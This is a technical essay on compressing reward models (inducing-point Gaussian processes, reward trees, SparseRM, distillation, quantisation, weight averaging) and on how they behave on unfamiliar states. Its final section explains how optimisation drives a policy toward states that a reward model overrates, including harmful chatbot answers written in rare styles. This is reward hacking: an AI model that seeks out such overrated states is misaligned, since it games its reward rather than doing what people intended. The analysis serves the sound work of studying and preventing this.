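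The fully independent training conditional (FITC) comes from Snelson and Ghahramani's *Sparse Gaussian Processes using Pseudo-inputs*. It keeps the variance that remains at each training state given the inducing points, but ignores the remaining covariance between states. In effect, each training state gets its own extra noise, which is zero at an inducing point and rises to the prior variance far from all inducing points.

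The variational method makes the same predictions as DTC, according to Titsias, in *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, but trains on a different objective. DTC maximises the log-probability of y under the covariance Q + σ²I. The variational method subtracts from this

tr(K − Q) / (2σ²),

where the trace adds up the remaining variances at the training states. With this term, the objective can never exceed the log-probability of y under the full Gaussian process. For a fixed kernel, raising it therefore always brings the approximation closer to the full model.

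To compare the four, suppose the training data do include the empty cup, with a recorded reward of −5 at x = 4. The noise variance is 0.01, and the inducing points stay at 0 and 1.

| Method | Mean at x = 4 | Variance at x = 4 | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian process | −4.95 | 0.01 | log-probability of y under K + σ²I |
| SoR | −0.03 | 0.00 | the same with Q in place of K |
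| DTC | −0.03 | 1.00 | same as SoR |
| FITC | −0.02 | 1.00 | same as SoR, plus each state's remaining variance as noise |
| Variational | −0.03 | 1.00 | same as DTC, minus the trace term |

All four compressed models miss the recorded reward by almost 5. The full model gets it nearly right, so the error comes from compression. The empty cup is a familiar state, since it is in the training data, but it has no inducing point nearby. A large error bar in DTC, FITC or the variational method can therefore mean either that people never judged a state like this one or that compression discarded their judgement, and more human feedback fixes only the first problem.

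DTC and FITC also differ in how much an uncovered state affects the predicted reward at covered ones. DTC assumes that the inducing points predict the reward at x = 4 exactly, so it attributes the whole discrepancy there to noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This shifts the reward at x = 1 from −1.98 to −2.06, which reduces the discrepancy slightly. FITC allows for much more noise at x = 4 and leaves the reward at x = 1 unchanged at −1.98.

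For states near the training data but far from the inducing points, Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen describe a remedy called augmentation, which temporarily adds the state to the inducing points. In the cup example, this restores the full model's prediction of −4.95 with a variance of 0.01. However, the user has to keep the training data, and the operations needed for each prediction grow in proportion to nm. With ten thousand training states and a hundred inducing points, each prediction takes about a million operations, compared with a hundred for the mean alone without augmentation, so most of the benefit of compression is lost. Augmentation also needs recorded rewards, which demonstrations don't include.

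### How training moves the points and the noise

The example kept the inducing points fixed, but in practice an optimiser often moves them while it fits the kernel and the noise, and the choice of objective then matters a lot. Titsias trained three of the methods with 15 inducing points on a one-dimensional data set reduced to 20 examples. The variational method reproduced the full Gaussian process. DTC, which uses the same prediction formula, produced a curve that ran through the training points, with erratic error bars.

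Snelson and Ghahramani found another problem with the DTC objective when they started all the inducing points at the left end of a one-dimensional data set. Under FITC, the points spread out across the data because moving a point towards an uncovered region immediately reduces the extra noise there. Under DTC, they soon got stuck, leaving much of the data without a nearby point.

FITC's extra noise can also make the model underestimate the noise in the data, as Bauer and colleagues showed. In their test with 100 data points and 8 inducing points, the full model estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274, while the FITC objective was best when the noise was practically zero. This can happen when inducing points are placed beside data that happen to lie close to the curve, where little noise is needed, and the extra noise accounts for the rest. A casual check would have missed the problem,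 because the mean still looked sensible and the data lay well within the error bars. But the noise estimate no longer measures how much people disagree, so a system that uses it to decide where further human judgements would help could make serious mistakes.

Bauer and colleagues also started both methods at the correct answer, with an inducing point on each of the 100 training inputs. There, both methods match the full model and have an objective of 33.89 (lower is better). The variational method stayed there. The optimiser for FITC moved away and reached 28.39, with many of the points on top of one another. Points that coincide have the same effect as a single point, so FITC had improved its score by discarding part of its capacity. In another test, with 1,024 examples in four dimensions, FITC's predictions got better, then worse, then better again as the number of inducing points rose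 from 16 to 1,024.

Secondmind's *Sparse GPs*, a company blog post, describes a researcher who tried to replicate a published FITC result and found that the model overfitted. The model worked only when he stopped the optimiser after 100 iterations, as the original paper had specified. The post concludes that good results with FITC may come from the approximation or from stopping early, so they are weak evidence that the kernel is good.

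The variational method instead overestimates the noise. Titsias shows that at the method's optimum, the estimated noise variance equals the average squared error of the fit plus tr(K − Q)/n. In the cup example with three training states, the uncovered state alone adds 0.33, while the true noise variance is 0.01. A reward model with too few inducing points will therefore tend to treat real differences in reward as human inconsistency and smooth them away. Adding inducing points reduces the problem, because an extra point can never make the variational objective worse.

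Bauer and colleagues recommend the variational method if one optimises it carefully. Rossi, Heinonen and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited*, arguing that its advantage lies in training and that FITC predicts more accurately once something else prevents overfitting. They give the positions of the points and the kernel parameters a prior and sample from the posterior instead of optimising them. In their experiments, FITC trained this way consistently did better than the variational equivalent. The two papers mostly agree about the fault in FITC, which appears when one optimises its objective directly. Sampling requires more computation and expertise, so the variational method still seems the safer default for a small team.

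Recent work has focused on making the variational method more accurate. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, let the remaining variance at the training points be smaller than the prior implies, and report results at least as good with the same amount of computation. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) relaxes the same assumption. Both reduce compression error, but even a perfect approximation would return to the prior mean far from the data, because the full Gaussian process does.

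### Features with zero weight

Even a correct variance gives no warning about a difference that the kernel ignores. Suppose the cup example has a second feature z, the temperature of the drink, in units of 10 degrees above 20 °C. Every drink in training was between 15 and 25 °C, so temperature never affected how bad a spill was. The kernel has a weight λ for this feature:

k = exp(−½ [(x − x′)² + λ(z − z′)²]).

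Both inducing points are at z = 0. Now the robot tilts a 70 °C drink by 30 degrees, so x = 1 and z = 5, and the spill could scald someone.

| Weight λ on temperature | Mean | Variance, exact conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.76 | 0.22 |
| 0 | −2.00 | 0 |

With a weight of zero, the scalding drink is at distance zero from the inducing point at x = 1, so the model predicts the same reward as for a cold spill, with no uncertainty. With a weight of 1, the predicted reward is even further from the true reward, but its high variance makes clear that the prediction is unreliable.

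None of the better approximations would help here, because K − Q is also zero at this state. A full Gaussian process with the same kernel would also treat the hot drink as a cold one, so this is a generalisation error, and comparing the compressed model with the full one would not reveal it.

GPIRL's prior shrinks the weight of a feature that never varied in training. A weight can also end up near zero when the feature varied only within a harmless range. The data support that small weight within the range they cover, but it can't be assumed to apply outside that range, such as at 70 °C. The reward also fails to respond to temperature if the designer leaves it off the list of features.

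This behaviour scores well when the test data resemble the training data. Bauer and colleagues used pumadyn32nm, a benchmark with 32 features. A full Gaussian process trained on a subset of the data gave substantial weight to only four features and had a test error of 0.209. The variational method with 40 inducing points failed to find these four when it learned everything at once, and its error was 0.979. When it started from the FITC solution, it found all four and its error fell to 0.212, so the earlier failure came from the optimiser rather than the objective. Snelson and Ghahramani, who fitted FITC to the same benchmark, found only two of the four.

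An optimiser can therefore give almost no weight to a feature that matters even within the training data. That mistake at least produces a high test error. If a feature matters only outside the training data, giving it zero weight does not raise the test error, so anyone following the usual advice to drop irrelevant features will tend to drop it.

### Changing the prior mean

The simplest protection against the empty cup is a pessimistic prior mean. If it is −3, the prediction is −3 plus a correction that fades with distance from the inducing points. The stored rewards are still −1 and −2, but the prediction is −2.91 at x = 2 and −3.00 at x = 4, so both states now rank below the known ones. This works even with the deterministic conditional, whereas a lower confidence bound needs a variance because it subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

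The designer has to set the default relative to the stored rewards, since −3 would be optimistic in a model whose values were −10 and −11. The default also affects predictions between the points, raising the mean at the midpoint, x = 0.5, from −1.65 to −1.35. The larger drawback is that the policy will avoid unfamiliar states that are good, and so will not collect the evidence that could correct the model. That is acceptable for a robot with a full cup, but less so if the purpose is to find better ways of doing a task. A pessimistic default also does not help with the scalding drink, because the kernel treats it as familiar.

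Levine and Koltun offer an alternative in which the reward can add a weighted sum of chosen features to the Gaussian process, so that far from the points the prediction follows a straight line. In the cup example, the line through the two stored rewards is −1 − x, which gives a sensible −5 at x = 4. But if the robot tips the cup the other way, to x = −4, the line gives +3, the highest reward in the example, for an equally empty cup. Unlike a constant default, a linear trend puts no limit on the size of such an error, so it is safe only if the designer has good reason to expect the trend to continue.

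### Placing more points

If a full reward model exists, an engineer can query it at each extra inducing point, which reduces compression error but copies any generalisation error. Adding a point in a region with no evidence can make the reward model look more reliable there than it is. Suppose GPIRL adds a third point at x = 4, with the same kernel and no demonstrations nearby. The penalty pulls the new value to −0.02, which the model already predicted, so the reward function does not change anywhere. But the variance at x = 4 drops from 1.00 to 0 because the formula treats stored values as known, so it no longer shows that the prediction there is unsupported.

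A method that keeps a distribution over the stored values should avoid this, since without data the distribution at x = 4 would stay close to the prior. This protection may be incomplete in practice, because *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that a widely used version of the variational method can be overconfident at inducing points far from the training data. With 64 learned points, the distance from the points to the nearest data, in length scales, grew with the number of features, so the problem is probably worse for rewards with many features.

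The number of points needed to cover the space also grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each feature can range over four length scales and the points are one length scale apart. Two features then need 25 points, five need 3,125, and ten need almost ten million. Fewer points can be enough when the data fill the space and the function is smooth. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) guarantees an accurate approximation for T observations with a number of inducing variables of order T^(d/(d+2s)), where d is the number of input dimensions and s measures smoothness. For ten thousand observations and s = 2, ignoring constant factors, this is about 6 for one dimension, 720 for ten and 3,600 for 32. The last figure is over a third of the data, so compression achieves little. The guarantee also covers only accuracy relative to the full Gaussian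 process, not whether the full model's reward is what people want.

Titsias's results suggest that even a small problem can require many inducing points. With 455 training examples of Boston house prices, the variational method needed around 200 to match the full model closely.

### Keeping feature weights above zero

The direct remedy in the scalding-drink example is to set a minimum for the feature weights. With the drink at x = 1 and a minimum weight of λ on temperature, the exact conditional variance is 1 − exp(−λz²). At 70 °C, a minimum of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.92, which is a clear warning, while a minimum of 0.01 gives only 0.22.

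But the floor also applies to harmless features. Suppose a model has 28 irrelevant features, as pumadyn32nm does, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference between a typical state and an inducing point is then about 2 for each feature. With a floor of 0.1, the irrelevant features alone raise the variance to 0.996 and shrink the mean to 6 per cent of its distance from the default, even when every relevant feature matches. The model then treats nearly every state as unfamiliar, and its predictions reflect little of what it learned. With a floor of 0.01, these features still raise the variance to 0.43, more than the 0.22 that the same floor produces for the scalding drink.

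A floor is therefore practical only for a short list of features that a designer considers dangerous, such as temperature or distance to a person, and it cannot help with a danger that nobody thought of.

Averaging over several possible weights, as Rossi and colleagues do when they sample the kernel parameters, is gentler. If weights of 0 and 1 on temperature are equally plausible, the two versions of the model predict −2 and 0 for the scalding drink. The combined prediction has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is the average variance within the versions and 1 comes from their disagreement. Each prediction then requires a separate calculation for every sampled kernel, which multiplies the computation. The method also depends on the weight being uncertain. If temperature varied between 15 and 25 °C in training and plainly made no difference, almost every sampled weight would be close to zero,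 and the variance for the scalding drink would be nearly as low as before.

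## Linear, tree, sparse-feature and distilled reward models

Other ways of compressing a reward model behave very differently from inducing points when a state is far from the data. In the cup example, the known rewards are −1 for an upright cup (x = 0) and −2 for a slight spill (x = 1). The straight line through them is −1 − x. A decision tree with one split at x = 0.5 gives −1 for any x below the split and −2 for any x above it. The table compares both with the inducing-point model and includes a cup tipped fully in the opposite direction (x = −4).

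| Model | x = −4 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +3.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −5.00 |
| Tree, split at 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Inducing points | 0.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −0.02 |

All three match the known rewards exactly, so they cannot be ranked by fit. The two known rewards do not restrict the reward at x = 4. Adding c·x(x − 1) to the line leaves the rewards at x = 0 and x = 1 unchanged but adds 12c at x = 4, so the empty cup can be given any reward by choosing c.

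The choice of model still determines what the robot does. If the robot has already tilted the cup by 30 degrees, tipping it further until it is empty lowers the predicted reward by 3 under the linear model, leaves it unchanged under the tree, and raises it by almost 2 under the inducing-point model.

### Reward trees

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) showed that engineers can learn a reward tree directly from human comparisons. Each leaf of the tree covers its own region of states and actions. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) divides the learning into four stages. The algorithm estimates a total reward for each recorded clip with the Bradley–Terry model, uses these totals to calculate a reward for each leaf, grows the tree by adding splits, and then prunes it. Each split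 compares a single feature with a threshold.

The tree keeps its thresholds and one reward per leaf, and discards all variation within a leaf. The outermost leaves extend indefinitely, so an unfamiliar state gets the reward of whichever leaf it falls into, however far it is from the training data. Every prediction therefore stays between the rewards of the worst and best leaves. This prevents runaway predictions such as the line's +3, but it also limits how low a state can score. If people judged only small spills, the tree would give the worst possible accident the same reward as a small spill.

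The tree's predictions between the known states are also arbitrary, because any threshold between 0 and 1 fits the two rewards. A cup at x = 0.7 gets −2 if the threshold is 0.5 and −1 if it is 0.9.

The main advantage of a tree is that people can read it. In the cup example, one of the tree's two rules is "tilt above 15 degrees: −2", and a reader can see that this gives an emptied cup the same penalty as a slight spill. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) argue for trees on these grounds in *Reward Learning with Trees*. Readability helps with silent failures because people can inspect a rule without an error bar or test data from unfamiliar states. This works only if the tree is small and the reader understands its features.

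*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) extends trees to images by using soft splits, which let gradient descent train the whole tree. According to the aircraft paper, the splits in such trees combine many features and are much harder to read. Soft splits can also mislead anyone who treats them as a measure of confidence. Suppose a soft split sends a share sigmoid(4(x − 0.5)) of each state to the right-hand leaf. The share is 0.88 for the slight spill, which people have judged, and over 0.99999 for the empty cup, which they haven't.

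Bewley and colleagues found reward trees broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks with many features, and fairly robust to scarce or corrupted data. They compared two ways of learning from preferences, so their results don't show how much is lost by compressing an existing network into a tree. Tests of that loss on unfamiliar states are hard to find, and all the tree papers cited above date from 2023 or earlier.

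### A linear layer on a frozen embedding

For language models, the reward model that takes the least compute is usually a linear layer on top of a network that is already trained. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, and the reward is w·z + b. Training leaves the network frozen and fits only the weights w, since b cancels whenever two rewards are compared.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, plain gradient descent changes w only along z(A) − z(B), the difference between the two embeddings in each comparison. Embeddings from Google's Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 numbers, so a thousand comparisons provide no evidence about at least 2,584 independent directions. If w starts at zero, it stays at zero in those directions and the reward does not depend on them, just as it does not depend on temperature in the scalding-drink example. If w starts at random values, it keeps them in those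 directions, and they arbitrarily raise or lower the reward for unfamiliar responses. A penalty on large weights shrinks these random values during training.

Unlike the straight line in the cup example, a linear layer on a language model often can't predict arbitrarily high rewards. Most current models rescale the final embedding z to a roughly fixed length, which limits how large w·z can be. The responses closest to this limit are those whose embeddings point most nearly in the direction of the weight vector w, and they may not resemble anything people have rated. A standard linear layer doesn't estimate the uncertainty in its predictions, although a Bayesian version can.

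### SparseRM

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the language model, but restricts the reward to a small set of directions in the embedding. It finds these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often name the concept that a direction represents.

For each preferred and rejected response in the training data, SparseRM takes the embedding of the last token from a chosen layer. It then compares how often each dictionary direction is active in the preferred and rejected responses. It keeps the 128 directions with the largest gap in favour of preferred responses and the 128 with the largest gap in favour of rejected ones. A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units converts an embedding's inner products with these 256 directions into a reward. Training pushes the preferred response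 to score higher than the rejected one by at least a fixed margin. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this margin loss leaves the reward's zero point undetermined.

As described, the small network has about 132,000 parameters, and Liu and colleagues put it at under 1 per cent of the parameters trained in conventional reward models. This mostly reduces training and storage requirements, because SparseRM still has to run Gemma-2-9B up to layer 31 of 42 to score a response.

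The researchers trained each reward model on about 1,000 labelled pairs. They compared SparseRM with DenseRM, which gives the small network the full embedding instead of the 256 numbers. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of held-out pairs each reward model ranked correctly. The last three show how well a policy did after training on pairs of its own responses, excluding those the reward model flagged as mislabelled.

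| Measure | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, DenseRM | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Reward accuracy, SparseRM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Reward accuracy, random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Policy score, no reward model | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Policy score, DenseRM | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Policy score, SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

On familiar data, discarding over 90 per cent of the numbers barely reduces accuracy. But random directions do nearly as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions capture what people care about.

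The policy scores are the paper's only evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar data, and they are indirect. The policy's own responses differ from the training pairs, and for truthfulness the questions differ too. The reward model was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and then scored answers to school science questions. SparseRM produced a better policy than DenseRM on all three data sets, despite being no more accurate on held-out pairs. But the differences are only 0.3 to 1.2 points, and the paper gives no error bars. For comparison, an accuracy of 80 per cent on 1,000 test examples would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

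To explain the result, Liu and colleagues measure how similar the policy's responses are to the training data. They find higher similarity in the 256 selected directions than in the full embedding, and conclude that the selected features are more stable. That may be right, but similarity would also be higher if SparseRM had discarded the directions in which the new responses differ from the training data.

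### A concept that SparseRM did not select

The selection rule favours concepts that are common in the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 preferred responses and 1,000 rejected ones. A direction for negation is active in 500 of the preferred responses and 300 of the rejected ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. A direction for dangerous chemical mixtures is active in 2 preferred responses and 12 rejected ones, a gap of 1 point. The rule probably won't select the second direction, even though a dangerous mixture is a far more serious reason to reject a response. A concept that never appears in the training data has a gap of zero.

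If a missing concept's direction is perpendicular to all 256 selected directions, the reward doesn't respond to it. Usually it will overlap with at least one of them, because the dictionary has many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. For example, if the missing concept has a cosine of 0.1 with a selected direction and both have length 1, a response that expresses the concept with strength 10 raises the selected direction's number by 1. This could raise or lower the reward, and nobody trained the model on how the concept should affect it.

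Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues selected fewer than 128 directions on each side, probably because useful features were missing. This is their closest evidence on the effect of a missing concept, which they did not test directly. Selecting more than 128 helped little and sometimes made the model worse.

A selected concept can also mislead. One of the ten strongest directions for TruthfulQA represents negation or disagreement. This is a reasonable clue in a test where the true answer is often that a popular belief is wrong, but it would be a poor one for questions whose true answer is yes.

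### Distilled networks

Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the full reward model's scores on many inputs. On other inputs, the small network's predictions depend on its own architecture. A ReLU network, for example, is piecewise linear, so its reward eventually changes at a constant rate as the input moves in any fixed direction. That rate comes from the fit to the distillation inputs and may be unrelated to how the full model's reward changes that far out.

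The full model can score states without human labels, so engineers can add as many unfamiliar states to the distillation set as they like. If the full model correctly scores an empty cup at −5, the small network can learn this from a few examples near x = 4, but not from examples only between 0 and 1. Like extra inducing points, the added states reduce only compression error.

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) transfers a large language model's ability to judge answers to a reward model initialized from a smaller student model. It trains the reward model mainly on the student's own answers, because the student writes differently from the large model and its text would be unfamiliar to a reward model trained on the large model's answers. This is sensible, but further training will change what the student writes, and the reward model's training data won't reflect those changes.

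A direct test would compare a full reward model with its distilled copy on pairs sorted by distance from the distillation set. Such results are hard to find, but the accuracy of ordinary reward models of different sizes gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a smaller model might lose. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2 models on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 95.1 per cent of pairs and the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 87.5 per cent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports 72.0 and 64.7 per cent for the same two models on other pairs, where a different reward model supplied the correct answers. The smaller model is between 7 and 8 points less accurate in both cases. These models were not distilled from one another, so a distilled model of the same size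 could do better or worse.

### Quantised and low-rank weights

Quantisation keeps every weight of the reward model but stores it less precisely. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values within its block, and the model needs roughly a quarter of the memory it would need with 16-bit weights. Engineers usually check that benchmark accuracy has barely changed, but Shewale and colleagues show that this check can miss many reversed decisions. They applied four 4-bit methods to eight reward models and counted the RewardBench pairs whose ranking reversed. In a one-billion-parameter model, the NF4 method changed accuracy only from 88.41 to 88.38 per cent but reversed 119 of the 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across all models and methods, between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of decisions reversed, with the smallest models affected most.

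Their explanation treats quantisation as random noise in the difference between two rewards. If the full model's difference is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of a reversal is

P(reversal) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference half as large as σ reverses 31 per cent of the time, and one twice as large only 2 per cent. The formula overestimated the total number of reversals for every ordinary reward model they tested, but its main implication held, since at least 89 per cent of the reversals occurred where |m| was below 2σ. It was less reliable for language models that judge by choosing A or B. For one of these it predicted reversals in 24 per cent of pairs, and the true figure was 38.

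Quantisation is risky when the full model scores two responses almost equally, which is not the same as the responses being unfamiliar. If the full model wrongly prefers an unfamiliar response by a wide margin, the quantised model will almost certainly make the same generalisation error.

Shewale and colleagues included some deliberately misleading inputs, although they did not sort their pairs by distance from the training data. Compression reversed 12 to 13 per cent of the one-billion-parameter model's decisions on pairs designed to trick a judge, compared with low single digits for easy chat. They also gave the models 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Simple rounding to 4 bits raised the rate at which the smallest model preferred a wrong solution from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent. With NF4, the Skywork models below 8 billion parameters had 73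 harmful reversals and 35 helpful ones, but a second family of models had 13 harmful and 41 helpful. Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the effect for each model and method.

Compressing the weights more accurately does not guarantee better decisions either. In the one-billion-parameter model, GPTQ, which adjusts the rounding to preserve each layer's output, had about a third of the output error of simple rounding. But it reversed 9.2 per cent of decisions, compared with 7.0 per cent for simple rounding.

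How much the reversals matter depends on how people use the scores. When the original and NF4 versions of that model each picked the best of 64 solutions, they chose different solutions for half of the problems. Most of these pairs reached the same answer in different ways, so the final answer differed for only 4.5 per cent of problems. In tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving advice, a different choice could matter more.

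Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-256 version needs 2.1 million. The low-rank version removes some directions completely, unlike quantisation, which slightly disturbs all of them. If the engineer keeps the directions that the training inputs use most, the layer loses those that only unfamiliar inputs would use, so it cannot respond to what is new about those inputs. A low-rank adapter such as LoRA does not have this problem, because it keeps the full weights and adds a small correction to them. The measurements by Shewale and colleagues cover reduced precision only, so they can't be used to estimate how many decisions a low-rank version would reverse.

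### Averaging several reward models into one

An ensemble runs several reward models and averages their scores, which multiplies the computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' weights instead, producing one model of the original size. This works if all the models started from the same pretrained network, because their weights then stay similar enough that the averaged model also works well. The two methods give identical scores for models that are linear in their weights, but only approximately equal scores for deep networks.

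Ramé and colleagues tested the accuracy of reward models on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by models that had not produced the training data. Averaging the weights of two reward models worked about as well as averaging their scores, and both methods improved on the individual models by less than a percentage point. When they swapped a quarter of the training labels, weight averaging was slightly more accurate than score averaging on the unfamiliar summaries and reproduced fewer of the wrong labels.

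A simplified two-layer model explains the difference between an ensemble and a weight average. If a fraction p of the training runs learn a feature, it keeps a strength of p in the ensemble and p² in the weight average. For a feature that one run in five learns, those strengths are 0.2 and 0.04. The stronger suppression in the weight average is useful when the feature comes from wrong labels. However, a feature that signals a rare danger may also appear in only a few runs, and weight averaging would suppress it just as strongly.

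More recent work suggests that averaging has mixed effects. In *Merge and Guide* (2025), which uses reward-like scores to steer a language model as it writes, merged models performed almost the same as ensembles. Fu and Xue (2025) tested merging more directly in *UMM-RM* by training a reward model whose layers contain eight parallel parts, called experts, and then averaging the experts into one. In the version that used six selected experts at a time, merging raised accuracy on all three test sets. But when a policy was trained against the merged model, the policy's quality rose to a higher peak and then fell, while with the unmerged model it generally kept rising. In the version that used four experts at a time, the policy trained against the merged model reached high quality sooner and stayed fairly stable.

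Accuracy in that study was low, with the merged six-expert model right on only 58 to 61 per cent of pairs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data measured the policy's quality, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Even so, the six-expert result is evidence against choosing a compression method by accuracy on held-out pairs.

Weight averaging also discards the disagreement between the models. Suppose two reward models give the empty cup −8 and +4. An ensemble reports an average of −2 and can also show that its members are 12 apart. The weight-averaged model gives only a score near −2. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) found that merging worsened one model with a built-in uncertainty estimate, although it helped another type.

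### Behaviour far from the data

| Method | Behaviour far from the data | Does it give an uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing points | Returns to the prior mean, usually zero | Yes, unless the implementation sets the variance to zero |
| Linear layer on a frozen embedding | Follows a straight line in the embedding, with a ceiling if the network fixes the embedding's length | No, but a Bayesian version does |
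| Reward tree | Keeps the reward of the leaf the state falls into | No, but people can read the rules |
| SparseRM | Responds to unselected concepts weakly, arbitrarily or not at all | No |
| Distilled network | Depends on the small network's architecture, and follows a straight line with ReLU units | No, unless it also learns to copy the full model's uncertainty |
| Quantised weights | Stays near the full model, with reversals mainly in close decisions | Only if the full model does |
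| Low-rank weights | Ignores differences in the removed directions | Only if the full model does |
| Averaged weights | Roughly averages the original models' predictions | No, because the disagreement between the models is lost |

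## How optimisation takes a policy to unfamiliar states

The differences between these methods matter mostly because policies move away from the training data. Training selects a policy for high predicted reward, and a prediction can be high either because the state is good or because the reward model overrates it. The policy avoids states the model underrates, at worst missing an opportunity, but goes to states the model overrates. The worst overestimates tend to be in unfamiliar states, where few human judgements constrained the model's predictions.

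A reward model with a low average error can still have large errors in rare states. Suppose its mean error is 0.01 on its training data, and one region of states holds 0.1 per cent of that data. If the model is exact everywhere else, its mean error in that region is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10. A policy that behaves like the training data enters the region about once in a thousand steps, so the error hardly matters. A policy trained to maximise the predicted reward may spend all its time there, and the model's mean error is then 10, a thousand times its error on the training data.

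### When a low training error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) formalises this arithmetic as theorems. Lukas, who wrote it with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, summarises the theorems in a post on the forum LessWrong.

Let h be the intended reward, r the learned one, and D the distribution of states and actions in the training data. The theorems measure error as the average of |r − h| over D, divided by the range of h (its highest value minus its lowest). They measure a policy by its regret, the intended reward it loses compared with the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. For a chosen error ε and regret L, D is "safe" if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

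If D gives every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough ε always makes it safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of h) × (smallest probability in D) × L,

where J is the total discounted reward that a policy earns and γ is the discount factor. The range of J is at most the range of h divided by 1 − γ, so ε has to be below about 0.7 times the smallest probability times L. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007. Nobody could check this in practice, because a test set of a million examples would contain the rarest combination about once. The requirement isn't an artefact of a loose proof either, since the paper shows that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

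In practice an engineer fixes ε and asks whether the data are good enough. The data are unsafe if some policy with a regret of at least L visits only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could then give everything this policy does slightly more than the highest intended reward and be exact everywhere else. Its error on those states and actions would be barely larger than the range of h, so its average error would stay within ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under the reward model.

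Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. For an error of ε, no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no states and actions, because no distribution can cover all of them well. If the error is 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough.

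The paper also derives an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. But the coefficients depend on the intended reward, which nobody knows outside toy problems.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Language-model developers usually add a penalty to keep the policy close to a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

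KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the responses y that π writes,

where π is the new policy and π₀ the reference. It is zero if the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

With such a penalty, full coverage and a small enough error guarantee that the new policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference can be improved. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. A weaker form of the impossibility result also still holds, in which the data are unsafe if the worst possible policy stays within a region whose probability is at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a constant that depends on the penalty. A region therefore has to be rarer to be dangerous than it would without the penalty.

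The reason is that the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the reference policy writes a certain bad response once in a million responses. If all other responses have equal predicted rewards, the bad one makes up half of the new policy's output when the reward model overrates it by 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or about 1.4. For a response that appears once in a trillion, the required overestimate is about 2.8. A mean error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10,000 on the first response and ten billion on the second. The error that training allows therefore grows in proportion to a response's rarity, much faster than the overestimate needed to outweigh the penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

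Another theorem covers RLHF when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and training responses come from the reference policy. The training data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to generate. Lukas expects this to hold for real language models, which assign most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible responses.

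These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas accepts that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, because the theorems show that low training error doesn't prove safety but give no estimate of how often it misleads.

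### Applying the theorems to a compressed model

The definition of a safe distribution doesn't depend on how the reward model was produced, so a compressed model q can replace r. The combined compression and generalisation error must then stay within ε. An engineer who measures only the compression error can at best bound regret as measured with the full model.

The favourable theorem is harder to apply to a compressed model. The rarer the least likely state is in the training data, the smaller the error the theorem requires, but a model with two inducing points cannot fit an arbitrary reward. Beyond some point, more data will not reduce its error. The theorem also assumes that every state has some probability in the training data. The scalding drink violates this assumption because no drink in training was hotter than 25 °C.

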